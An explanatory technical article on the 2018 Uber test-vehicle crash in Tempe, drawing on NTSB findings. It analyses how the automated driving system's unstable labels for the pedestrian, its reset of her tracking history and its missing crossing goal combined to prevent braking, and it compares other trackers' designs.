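# The 2018 Uber Test-Vehicle Crash in Tempe: How Perception Output and System Design Combined

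## The crash and the system that was driving

On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, was controlling the vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), set up in 2015 to develop automated vehicles, had installed its own experimental ADS in a 2017 Volvo XC90 and was testing it on public roads. An ATG employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she did not do so in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months and published a timeline of what the software was doing in the last seconds before the impact.

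### The crash

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on the case, the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry, street-lit stretch of road with a 45 mph limit. The northbound side was widening there to make room for two left-turn lanes. Herzberg was walking east from the central median, with the bicycle at her left side. There was no crosswalk at that point; the nearest lay 380 feet to the north, at the junction with Curry Road. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use it, although a brick pattern in the shape of an X ran across the same median and looked like a path. (The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.)

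The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. The car was travelling north in the right-hand through lane at close to 45 mph. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene, and the operator was unhurt.

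The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph mostly for a planned right turn at Curry Road, rather than in response to the person in the road.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. From then until impact, the software changed her label repeatedly but never to "pedestrian", and it never braked hard.

### From sensor to brake

ATG designed the ADS to drive only on routes mapped in advance. On those routes, the ADS did everything a driver does, including changing lanes, turning and stopping at traffic lights. ATG kept it off highways, out of heavy rain and snow, and below 45 mph, but did not restrict driving in the dark.

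In *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a talk the software site InfoQ posted in June 2018, ATG engineer Matt Ranney divided the software into perception, prediction, planning and controls, each working on the output of the one before. The NTSB's account of the crash car follows the same sequence in smaller steps. Separating six steps makes the crash easier to understand: detection, classification, tracking, path prediction, motion planning and braking.

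Detection uses raw sensor returns to locate objects. The Volvo had one roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, eight radars, which do the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras. Only the radar and the lidar appear by name in the NTSB's log of how the system labelled Herzberg. The radar detected her first, and every later label came from the lidar. This order is consistent with their ranges, since the radar could reach 180 metres and the lidar somewhat over 100, and 350 feet is about 107 metres. In the recording from the system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact.

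Classification takes the combined data from the three kinds of sensor and outputs a class. ATG's system had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", which covered anything the system could not identify. A priority scheme favoured certain sensors over others and newer observations over older ones.

Tracking takes the successive positions of one object and outputs its speed and heading, along with the stored positions, which make up the object's tracking history. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), a paper by ATG researchers, gives a fuller list of a typical tracker's outputs: a box around the object, its position, velocity, acceleration and heading, and the rate at which the heading is changing. In the paper's example, the tracker updates all of these ten times a second. Tracking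 and classification run together, and in the crash car a change in an object's label affected which of its old positions the system would use.

Path prediction uses an object's label, map position and tracking history to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible trajectories. In Ranney's description, the software also ranks them. Uber's system used the label and map position to assign an object a goal, meaning an assumed destination or direction. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, would generally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

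Motion planning starts from the mapped route, adjusts it for traffic law and the predicted paths of everything nearby, and outputs a plan for the car's steering and speed. If an object's predicted path does not cross the car's, the planner does not steer or brake for it, however close it is. For example, it does not brake for a person who is predicted to stay in the next lane.

The last step, braking control, turns the plan into brake commands, while parallel controls operate the steering and throttle. ATG had added special rules for emergencies, and in this crash those rules kept the system from braking hard.

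The perception output is the position, speed and class that the perception software passes on for each object. The system logic is the designed rules that turn this output into predictions, plans and braking. A wrong class is a fault in the perception output, and it can affect braking only through the system logic.

### Learned parts and written rules

A machine-learning component is a piece of software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Smith, Denney and Pai use "learning-enabled components" in much the same sense in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, treats such a component as a specialised type of software component, to which parts of the standard should apply differently.

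Someone wrote a rule in ATG's system that gave no goal to objects labelled "other". Anyone with access to the code could read the rule, and it would work the same way every time. Nobody could write a comparable rule for what a bicycle looks like to a lidar at 80 metres, so people draw boxes around the bicycles, cars and pedestrians in recorded sensor data. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output matches the boxes well enough. The finished model may do well on scenes that resemble its training data and badly on an unusual one, and when it fails, there is often no line of code to identify as the mistake. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) note in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not apply well to such components.

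Engineers also repair a learned model differently from a written rule, by retraining it instead of rewriting it. Ranney described a test car that came too close to someone getting out of a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Pittsburgh, so the operator had to take over. The software had detected the person but not the open door. ATG's engineers labelled more data, retrained the model and ran the new version on a recording of the scene, where it left enough room.

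There is limited evidence about which parts of the crash car's software were learned. Ranney described ATG's perception software as "mostly learned models" and its prediction software as a mixture of hand-coded algorithms and learned models. He said ATG enforced traffic laws and speed limits in planning. But he was describing ATG's system in general, not the version in the Volvo. The NTSB refers to machine learning in general terms, as a reason to expect errors during development, and describes the classifier's inputs and outputs but not how ATG built it. We can therefore only infer that a learned component produced the wrong labels for Herzberg. The inference is fairly safe, since it would be surprising if ATG had written its classifier by hand while its perception software was mostly learned.

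The tracker is harder to classify as written or learned. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), another ATG paper, describes a tracker that used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's motion from noisy measurements. Engineers choose the equations of such a filter, but ATG had also "trained" this one on a large amount of labelled data, so at least some of its numbers were fitted. Path prediction is mixed in a different way, because it can be done with hand-designed models or learned ones. Djuric and colleagues criticised hand-designed models for making assumptions that the data do not support, such as that traffic always follows lanes, and trained a neural network instead. Both papers deal with predicting the movements of vehicles, not pedestrians, and both appeared after the crash, so they do not establish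 what the Volvo was running in March. They do show that some components combined written and learned parts.

The crash raises the question of what a learned component's poor output and a designed rule's bad response to it each contributed to the result. The usual search for a broken part explains little here because the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A wrong label affects a car's steering and braking only through the rules that respond to it, and a rule that handles changing labels badly does no harm while the labels stay the same. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in when the software went wrong, so any answer must also consider her role and that of the company that relied on her.

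### The documents and how far to trust them

Three NTSB documents contain most of the evidence. The four-page *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, says that its contents are open to correction. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, released in November 2019 with the investigation's other working papers, describes the software in the most detail and contains the timeline of labels and predicted paths. The final report, HAR-19/03, repeats that timeline with small changes and adds the NTSB's analysis. The board adopted it on 19 November 2019 and reissued it in June 2020 to correct the title on one page.

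The preliminary and final figures do not always agree.

| | NTSB, preliminary | NTSB, final |
|---|---|---|
| First detection before impact | about 6 s | 5.6 s |
| Speed at first detection | 43 mph | 44 mph |
| System recognises an emergency | 1.3 s before impact | 1.2 s before impact |
| Deceleration above which braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre | 6.5 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Distance to the nearest crosswalk | about 360 ft | 380 ft |

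None of these gaps changes the story, and the final figures are the ones to use. The corrections about the operator and the lighting matter more. In 2018 the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use, and the preliminary report gives her account without contradicting it. By 2019 the NTSB had streaming records that covered the whole trip, and data showing that nothing on the interface had needed her input. The preliminary report also places Herzberg on a part of the road without direct lighting, but investigators who later stood there at night judged that the streetlights lit her path well enough for the operator to see her. The *Vehicle Automation Report* is also inconsistent about the car's cameras, giving the total as ten but listing eleven.

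A more serious limitation is that ATG itself supplied the system data. The company gave the NTSB a large dataset from the trip and, on request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which investigators used to draw up the timeline. ATG's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo were members of the NTSB's vehicle automation group. The companies were formal parties to the investigation, and hardly anyone outside ATG could have read its logs unaided, so this is not a sign of anything improper.

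The Volvo's own control modules independently stored data on the car's movements around the time of the impact, and the NTSB found them consistent with ATG's data. This supports the recorded speeds but not the labels and predicted paths, because Volvo's equipment did not record how ATG's software had classified anything. ATG's log is the only source for those. It is hard to see why a company would invent a record so damaging to itself, which is some reassurance. But the published timeline is only a selection. It lists the changes of label and predicted path, includes a warning that prediction depended on many factors beyond those in the table, and omits the classifier's confidence in its labels.

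## The labels the system gave the pedestrian

The NTSB's final report lists ten entries for Herzberg's label between the first detection and the last moment before impact. "No change" marks the entries where the label stayed the same but something else changed, such as the predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Sensor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | radar | vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | lidar | other |
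| 4.2 | 44.8 | lidar | vehicle |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | lidar | vehicle (no change) |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | lidar | vehicle and other, alternating several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | lidar | bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | lidar | bicycle (no change) |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | lidar | other |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | lidar | bicycle |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | lidar | bicycle (no change) |

Each label held until the next entry. The NTSB gives individual times for five of the changes (5.2, 4.2, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact). It also reports several changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, but does not say how many. The longest-lasting label was the final "bicycle", which held for the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

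The earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* has the same sequence in its table, but in the text the NTSB writes that the system initially classified Herzberg as "other". The first label in the table is "vehicle", from the radar. The final report omits the sentence, which may have referred to the lidar's first label, "other".

### Detection, class and persistence

The system detected Herzberg and tracked an object at her position until the crash. The radar detected her when she was about 10 feet east of the median kerb, and the lidar located her 0.4 seconds later.

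According to the NTSB's final report, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. This explanation is odd because, according to the same report, the system could classify people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians. It did not assign them a goal, but it could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. So the label was available on that stretch of road. Either the classifier took the map into account when it chose a label, which neither NTSB document states, or the explanation combines two separate failures, the wrong label and the wrong predicted path. The second reading seems more likely, but the first is still possible, since Ranney said that most of the autonomy software uses the map in some way.

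The sensor data probably contained enough information to identify a pedestrian. ATG later ran the recorded data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. But ATG was reporting on its own product, and by September it knew this scene very well. Its engineers also routinely retrained the software on scenes it had handled badly, so success on this recording is weak evidence of how the new version would have handled another person pushing a bicycle.

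The system's labels for Herzberg were both wrong and unstable. The instability was a separate problem because the system disregarded her tracking history each time the label changed. A constant label of "bicycle" would have been wrong, or at least debatable, but it would have avoided this problem.

### Why a label can change when the object has not

The sensor data on Herzberg and her bicycle kept changing as the car approached at about 20 metres per second. The car's lidar had 64 lasers, according to Ranney. Such a sensor samples the scene at roughly fixed angles, so halving the distance to an object roughly quadruples the number of returns from it. The distance to the impact point halved between the lidar's first detection and the first "bicycle" label, so the classifier had a much denser set of points by the end of that interval. Those points came from a walking person and a bicycle seen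 from the side.

Sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one account of the scene, adds other ways for a label to change. According to Ranney, ATG's perception software combined radar, lidar and camera data into a single stream of objects, each with a type and a simple trajectory, and the engineers wanted to "track an object over time as the same object". To do this, the software has to determine whether a new cluster of lidar points belongs to an object it is already tracking.

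The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes a two-layer tracker in *Boss*, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won a 2007 race for driverless vehicles. The lower layer extracts features from each sensor's data and tries to match them to objects the upper layer currently predicts. The upper layer then picks the best tracking model for each object, either a point or a box, and updates the object's estimated state. Because the upper layer chooses a model for an object it is already tracking, in principle it can change the model and keep the object's history.

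The NTSB's final report describes ATG's priority scheme as favouring certain sensors and newer observations. The earlier report refers to "tracking methods" instead of sensors, and the two terms are not quite equivalent. Neither report gives the ranking or the weights.

Favoring recent observations makes sense in traffic, where information goes out of date quickly, but it also lets more of the noise in the newest reading into the output. Suppose a classifier's score for "vehicle" alternates between 0.7 and 0.4 from one reading to the next, with the remainder going to "other". If the software uses only the newest reading, the label flips every time. If it instead keeps a running average, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest reading and 0.7 on the previous average, the score runs 0.70, 0.61, 0.64, 0.57 and eventually settles between about 0.52 and 0.58, so the label stays "vehicle".

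Averaging has a drawback too, because it can delay a correct change of label. An object that had scored a steady 0.9 for "vehicle" and then began to score 0.2 would keep that label for two more readings, even if the new scores were right. The NTSB does not say whether ATG smoothed its labels this way.

According to the log, only the first label came from the radar, so a switch between sensors can explain at most the change at 5.2 seconds. The later changes must have come from the lidar-based labeling itself, unless "by lidar" names only the leading sensor and the others also had some influence. At 5.2 seconds the system also treated the object detected by lidar as new, which suggests that it did not connect that object with the one detected by radar.

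### What ATG has disclosed about the learned parts

The main evidence that a learned component produced these labels is Ranney's remark that perception was mostly learned models. His slides from 6 March 2018, twelve days before the crash, add some support. They show ATG's release process starting with writing new software and updating machine-learning models, followed by simulation, track tests, a small test fleet and the full fleet. ATG was therefore already including learned models in its regular releases. The slides do not show which models were in the version on the Volvo.

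Two years later, Uber (2020) gave a fuller description in *Under the Hood of Uber ATG's Machine Learning Infrastructure*. Learned models in the perception software detected the objects in a scene and output each object's three-dimensional position and a probability for each possible type. If the 2018 classifier worked the same way, an object's label was the type with the highest probability, and the label could easily change when two types had similar probabilities.

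It is unclear where the class "other" came from. The model could have learned it from examples, as with "bicycle", or an engineer could have written a rule that assigned "other" whenever no type scored high enough. In the second case, the label would have alternated between "vehicle" and "other" as a learned score moved back and forth across a threshold that a person had chosen. The priority scheme also sounds like something engineers designed. The perception output may therefore have combined learned classifications with hand-written rules before the prediction software received it.

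ATG published a safety report, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, in November 2018. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) noted that the report discussed how to measure performance, which five earlier reports from other companies had barely touched. But Koopman's review on his safety blog, *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), found that ATG described how it used perception and not how it planned to validate it, apart from road testing and possibly some simulation. He added that other developers did not say much about this either.

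The research papers do not fill the gap, because they cover motion prediction and take a working detection and tracking system as given. Djuric and colleagues ran a detector and tracker over 240 hours of manual driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix to get training data for their predictor. *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to pedestrians and cyclists fifteen months after the crash.

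It is not known whether the classifier worked on each sensor separately or on the fused data, what confidence score it gave each label, or how many people pushing bicycles were in its training data. Without the confidence scores, it is impossible to tell whether the classifier gave two labels nearly equal scores or repeatedly gave high scores to wrong labels.

### What a frame-by-frame score leaves out

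Engineers usually test a detector by comparing its output with human labels, one frame at a time. Uber named precision and recall as two such measures for its perception models. Precision is the percentage of detections that are correct, and recall is the percentage of real objects that the model identifies correctly. Neither score depends on the order of the frames.

Take two imaginary detectors that watch one pedestrian for five seconds at ten frames a second. Both detect something in every frame.

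| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of labels | 10 wrong, then 40 right | 4 right, 1 wrong, repeated 10 times |
| Correct frames | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Changes of label | 1 | 19 |
| Longest correct run | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Precision and recall are 80% for both detectors. If the rest of the software needs half a second of unbroken "pedestrian" labels before it can use them, A supplies about 3.5 seconds of usable output and B supplies none. A is not better in every situation, though, because it is wrong for the entire first second. If the person is already close by then, that error could matter more than any of B's.

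In Tempe, the frame-by-frame score for "pedestrian" would have been zero, which would have revealed the problem without a measure of persistence. But a person pushing a bicycle is hard to label. If ATG's labellers would have accepted "bicycle", the system was right for 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, or 41% of the time. One poor scene also has little effect on an average over a large test set.

In addition to frame-by-frame scores, Uber described measures of safety and comfort for the movement of the whole vehicle, which ATG's engineers applied later in development. A flickering label would affect these measures if it made the car brake or swerve. In Tempe it did neither for most of the approach, and the car held a steady 44 to 45 mph, so a comfort score would have been acceptable.

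Simulation could miss the problem as well. Ranney's slides show two kinds. In one, ATG replayed recorded sensor data through the full software, so any flicker in the labels would reappear. In the other, a game engine replaced the sensors and perception software and supplied the perception output directly. An object in a game engine keeps the label its programmer gave it unless someone makes the label vary. These tests could show how the car responded to a correctly labelled jaywalker, but not to one whose label changed several times in a second.

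### Persistence as a requirement

Engineers can specify how long a label should last much more easily than they can describe how a pedestrian appears in lidar data. Temporal logic, a branch of logic with operators for time, lets them specify this duration precisely. A formula can state that a condition must hold always, or for the next half second. Dokhanchi, Balakrishnan, Fainekos and colleagues applied temporal logic to perception so that a program can check a detector's output against a written requirement.

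An obvious first attempt reads: at all times, if object *o* has label *k*, it keeps label *k* for the next *d* seconds. With G for "always" and G≤d for "throughout the next *d* seconds", this becomes

G( label(o) = k → G≤d( label(o) = k ) )

This is far too strict. The rule applies again at every frame, including the last frame of each *d*-second window, so the label can never change at all and the system can never correct a mistake. A better version applies only at the moment when an object acquires a label:

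G( new(o, k) → G≤d( label(o) = k ) )

Here new(o, k) means that *o* has label *k* now and did not have it in the previous frame. The formula sets a minimum duration for every label and allows changes after that.

With *d* set to half a second, the labels in the Tempe log break this rule repeatedly. The "vehicle" label that began 4.2 seconds before impact lasted about 0.4 seconds, so a program checking the rule in the car could have raised an alarm about 3.8 seconds before impact. The "other" label at 1.5 seconds lasted only 0.3 seconds. The "other" label at 5.2 seconds and both "bicycle" labels satisfy the rule. The alternating labels in the middle almost certainly include more violations, but the published log is too coarse to count them.

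The radar's first label also lasted only 0.4 seconds, but the rule might not catch it. At 5.2 seconds the system treated the lidar's object as new. If it did not link the two detections, it would have recorded one object disappearing and another appearing, not a change of label. A system could pass the test perfectly by giving every object a new identity whenever its label changed. To prevent this, a second rule can require that an object within sensor range does not vanish between frames, for example by checking that its box overlaps a box in the next frame.

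A car can check both requirements while driving, unlike precision or recall, because neither requires a human to identify the object. For the same reason, a system that labelled everything "other" forever would satisfy both. Engineers would still need a requirement about correctness, such as that a person near the road must be labelled "pedestrian" within half a second of the first lidar detection and must keep that label. They could test this only afterwards, on recordings that people have labelled.

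Engineers have to make *d* long enough that the prediction software can use the labels, but short enough that the car can correct a wrong label when better data arrive. They also have to decide what the car should do when a label breaks the rule, such as slow down or alert the operator. The ADS reported no system failure on the night of the crash, so any check ATG had on unstable labels did not treat these changes as a fault. Koopman found no step for requirements in the software process that ATG published eight months later, though he allowed that ATG might have had one and left it out of the diagram.

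## How a changed label erased the pedestrian's motion

Each time Herzberg's label changed, ATG's software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It still used her current position, but that alone did not show that she was walking across the road. The earlier positions may well have stayed in memory, since the NTSB writes in its final report that the system tracked her until the crash.

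### The prediction rules

The NTSB describes ATG's prediction rules in prose. In condensed form they look like this:

```
for each update of object o:

    if o is new, or its label has just changed:
        usable history = current position only
    else:
        usable history = all positions since the last change of label

    if label is "vehicle" or "bicycle", and o is in a travel lane:
        goal = continue along that lane
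        path = from goal and usable history

    if label is "pedestrian", and o is near a crosswalk:
        goal = cross there
        path = from goal and usable history

    if label is "pedestrian", and o is away from any crosswalk:
        goal = none
        path = from observed velocity, if the label has held

    if label is "other":
        goal = none
        path = stay at current position

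    if path meets the test vehicle's path:
        change the motion plan, or start hazard avoidance
```

It is an inference that the software assigned pedestrians at a crosswalk the goal of crossing, because the NTSB says only that it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from one. The published log shows only one predicted path at a time, although the software generated several.

An object labelled "other" counted as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. The NTSB explains in a footnote that the system could not determine such an object's general direction of travel. That is a reason to give the object no goal, but a poor reason to assume that it will stay where it is, because a tracker can measure an object's speed without classifying it.

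### Her labels under the rules

The log contains five different predictions for Herzberg.

| Predicted path | Seconds before impact | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | First radar detection |
| Static, left of the Volvo's lane | 5.2, 4.2, 2.6 and after each change between 3.8 and 2.7 | New or changed label, so no history |
| North along the left through lane | 3.9, 2.5 and between the changes from 3.8 to 2.7 | Label held, so a lane goal and a short history |
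| Static, partly in the Volvo's lane | 1.5 | "Other", so no goal and no history |
| North along the Volvo's own lane | 1.2 | "Bicycle" in that lane, so a lane goal |

Between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software therefore alternated between predicting that the object would stay where it was and predicting that it would travel north in the lane next to the Volvo's. Both predictions kept the object out of the Volvo's path, so neither triggered braking. Neither included any movement to the east, the only direction Herzberg was going.

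At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the Volvo's lane. The software treated her as a static object that required a response, and it planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking to the right, so this plan would have taken the car towards the place she was about to reach. It was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. By then the software had labelled her a bicycle again and expected her to travel along the lane, which put her fully in the Volvo's path. It now recognised the danger, but because of another wrong prediction, that she was a cyclist riding north ahead of the car.

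The log does not exactly match the rules the NTSB describes. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, an object in a travel lane that is newly labelled "bicycle" gets a lane goal even though it has no history. The final report says only that it could get one. In the log, the new labels at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact first produced a static prediction, and the lane goal followed 0.3 and 0.1 seconds later. At 1.2 seconds, the system assigned the lane goal immediately. The NTSB does not explain the difference, which would not have mattered at the two earlier times because both predictions placed the pedestrian outside the vehicle's path.

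### What two positions would have shown

The NTSB does not give Herzberg's walking speed, but its distances are enough for an estimate. (The calculation here is not the NTSB's.) At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 10 feet from the median kerb. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site, with a 4-foot bicycle lane on the far side and then the Volvo's lane, which was 13.6 feet wide. The middle of the Volvo's lane was therefore 51 − 4 − 6.8 = 40.2 feet from the median kerb. If the car hit her there, she had walked about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or 5.4 feet per second. Her distance from the kerb at *t* seconds before impact was then roughly

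distance = 10 + 5.4 × (5.6 − *t*) feet

This estimate assumes that she walked straight across at a steady speed and that the impact was near the middle of the lane. The NTSB says that at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began 19.8 feet from the kerb. The formula gives 19.2 feet for the same moment, so it is off by less than a foot.

In *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique of the Tempe police's reconstruction of the crash, Green uses a higher walking speed of 6.32 feet per second and puts the impact 8.14 feet inside the lane, about 1.3 feet beyond the middle. Moving the impact point that far raises the estimate only to 5.6 feet per second, so the two speeds still differ, but by too little to affect the argument.

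If the software had kept the pedestrian's positions from the first lidar detection, 5.2 seconds before impact, and from the change of label one second later, it could have estimated her speed. By the formula, she was at 12.2 feet and then at 17.6 feet, so she moved 5.4 feet in that second. At that speed, a straight path would have taken her to 17.6 + 4.2 × 5.4 = 40.3 feet after another 4.2 seconds, in the middle of the Volvo's lane as the Volvo arrived.

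The extrapolation necessarily agrees with the impact point, because the speed was derived from that point. The margin for error is more informative. The Volvo's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet from the kerb, so the extrapolation would still have put the pedestrian in it if the first of the two positions had been wrong by a foot and a half in either direction. At Green's higher speed, she would have reached about 44 feet, which is also inside the lane.

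A very short history is much less useful. In a tenth of a second she moved about half a foot. An object's measured centre can easily shift that much without the object moving, if the lidar sees only part of it and that part changes from one scan to the next. The system had a tenth of a second of history for its prediction at 2.5 seconds, and three tenths for its prediction at 3.9 seconds.

The resets only partly explain the wrong predictions. The software kept the "bicycle" label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about 1.1 seconds of usable history by the end. Herzberg moved nearly six feet sideways in that time, and a straight line through her positions would have led into the Volvo's lane. But until the label changed again, the software kept predicting that she would stay in the left through lane.

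Most likely, the lane goal outweighed the measured movement. The software may also have ranked a crossing path lower, or needed more than a second of data before relying on a sideways speed. In any of these cases, keeping the pedestrian's history across label changes might not have been enough alone. A predictor that simply extended her motion in a straight line from the two positions would have projected her into the Volvo's lane, but ATG's predictor did more than extend motion.

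### Why a designer might discard the history

The NTSB does not report why ATG used the reset rule. One plausible reason is that a track's past positions may belong to a different object. If a tracker matches a new detection to the wrong object, one object inherits the positions of another. *Multi-Object Tracking with Multiple Cues and Switcher-Aware Classification* (2019) reports that most of these identity switches happen when two targets meet and largely overlap. A sudden change of label can be a sign of such a mistake. If a track labelled "vehicle" becomes a "bicycle", a cyclist may have just passed a parked car, and the car's history would then lead the system to predict that the cyclist will stand still.

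Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software confused Herzberg with another road user, and the account mentions no one near her whom it could have confused with her. A wrong match should also produce other signs, such as a jump in position or a second object close by, and software can check for both before it discards an object's tracking history.

Later research suggests that trackers of the kind used in automated vehicles lose an object's history far more often than they confuse it with another object's. These trackers work with positions in three dimensions, where two road users do not overlap as they can in a camera image. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) found that almost all identity switches came from ending tracks too early. It cut switches by 96% by using a simple Kalman filter to keep predicting a lost object's position. *SimpleTrack* (2021) reduced early endings by 86% for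 vehicles and 70% for pedestrians, but they still accounted for 88% and 72% of the remaining switches. These tracks ended because the detector missed an object for a while, not because its label changed. The figures therefore do not measure the effect of ATG's rule, though they do show that discarding a track is not automatically the cautious choice.

Another plausible reason is that different kinds of objects move differently. A car cannot move sideways and nearly always travels in the direction it faces, while a pedestrian can turn on the spot. A tracker may therefore use a different motion model for each class. If the label changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle", a speed and heading calculated with the car model may be wrong. This justifies recalculating them with the new model, but the software needs the earlier positions to do so, and those are still valid.

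Treating classes separately also lets engineers tune the tracker for each one, which is useful because trucks and pedestrians differ so much in size and speed. ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, lists a package that can divide detections by class and run an independent tracker on each group, with its own matching thresholds. This option is off by default. With it on, an object whose label changed would move to another tracker and lose its tracking history.

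### Trackers that keep the history

A designer can avoid the problem by estimating an object's motion without using its label. Apollo, an open-source driving system started by the Chinese company Baidu, sorts objects into the same four classes as ATG's system. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes a tracker that matches lidar detections to existing tracks by features such as position, direction, size and the number of lidar points. It does not list the label among these features. A single Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity then estimates the motion of every object. With a tracker like this, Herzberg's earlier positions would have kept contributing to her estimated speed whatever the classifier called her, provided the matching worked.

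Apollo also carries class probabilities forward. It looks for the sequence of labels *y* that best fits the whole track, which amounts to maximising

score = Σ log P(*yₜ*) + Σ log A(*yₜ₋₁*, *yₜ*)

Here P is the probability that the neural network assigns to a label in one frame, and A is the probability that an object's label changes to a given label, or stays the same, from one frame to the next. Apollo's developers estimated A from a large number of recorded tracks. Suppose A is 0.95 for keeping a label and 0.05 for changing it, and one frame in a long run of "vehicle" frames scores 0.6 for "other" and 0.4 for "vehicle". In that frame, "other" scores 1.5 times as high as "vehicle". But keeping the label through both transitions is 19 × 19, or 361, times as likely as changing to "other" and back, so the label stays "vehicle".

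Smoothing of this kind would probably have removed much of the flicker in Tempe, but it could also have produced a consistently wrong label. If that label had been "vehicle", the software would have kept assigning Herzberg the goal of driving north in the next lane. Smoothing helps only if the software can also predict a path that does not fit the label.

Multiple-model tracking deals with this more directly. The software runs several motion models on the same positions at the same time, and after each new measurement it updates the weight *w* of each model *i*:

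new *wᵢ* = *wᵢLᵢ* / Σ *wⱼLⱼ*

*L* is the likelihood that the model gave to the position just measured, and the sum runs over all the models. A model of something driving straight along a lane assumes that its distance from the kerb stays constant. For Herzberg, that model's prediction would have been wrong by more than five feet after one second, and the model would have lost nearly all its weight to one that allowed her to walk across the road. Her measured motion would then have been evidence of what kind of object she was. ATG's system instead assigned the label first, and the label limited which motion the predictor could use.

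The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of another open-source driving system, uses a limited version of this idea. It runs pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that it can keep a track when the label changes from one to the other. It does the same for cars and large vehicles, which are hard to tell apart. In a code change on CodeScene, a code-review service, the tracker also blends labels over time by scaling down the probability of a newly seen class and adding it to the stored ones, instead of replacing the old label.

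Other changes of label may still break a track in Autoware. A table in its default settings determines which classes the tracker may match with each other, dividing eight classes into groups of one, four and three. The documentation does not give the order of the classes, but the sizes fit a group for unknown objects, one for cars, trucks, buses and trailers, and one for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. If that is right, every change in Herzberg's label would have moved her from one group to another. By default, Autoware also estimates the velocity of unknown objects but leaves it out of its output. ATG's rules were therefore less unusual than they look in the crash log, and the reasons for them still apply.

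Newer research trackers also use class to decide which histories belong together. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) describes a camera-based tracker that continues a missing object's track for a fixed number of frames by extrapolating its velocity. If the track still breaks, a later step can join the two pieces, but only if they have the same class. This step raised the paper's measure of correct matching from 14.53 to 16.71. The step needs data from after the break, so a car could not use it while driving.

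After the crash, ATG changed its system to use all of an object's previous positions even when the label changes. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software generates paths from those positions and the possible goals for the object's class. The change was in place when ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. ATG had been planning some technical changes before the crash, but the NTSB does not say whether this was one of them.

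### The missing goal

The rules also did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. ATG would have had to fix this omission separately from the history reset, which made the software ignore a person's earlier movement after every change of label.

Because crossing was not among the possible goals, the software could predict it only after the "pedestrian" label had held long enough for the software to measure the person's speed. If crossing had been included, the software could have considered that path as soon as it first applied the label.

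The gap affected cyclists too. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the system failed to predict Herzberg's goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". According to the log, once the system labeled her a bicycle, the only path it predicted from a goal was along a lane. ATG later added a goal of crossing in the middle of a block, but the NTSB describes this goal only for pedestrians. ATG re-simulated the crash using software with both the new goal and the retained history, so the result cannot show the effect of either change alone.

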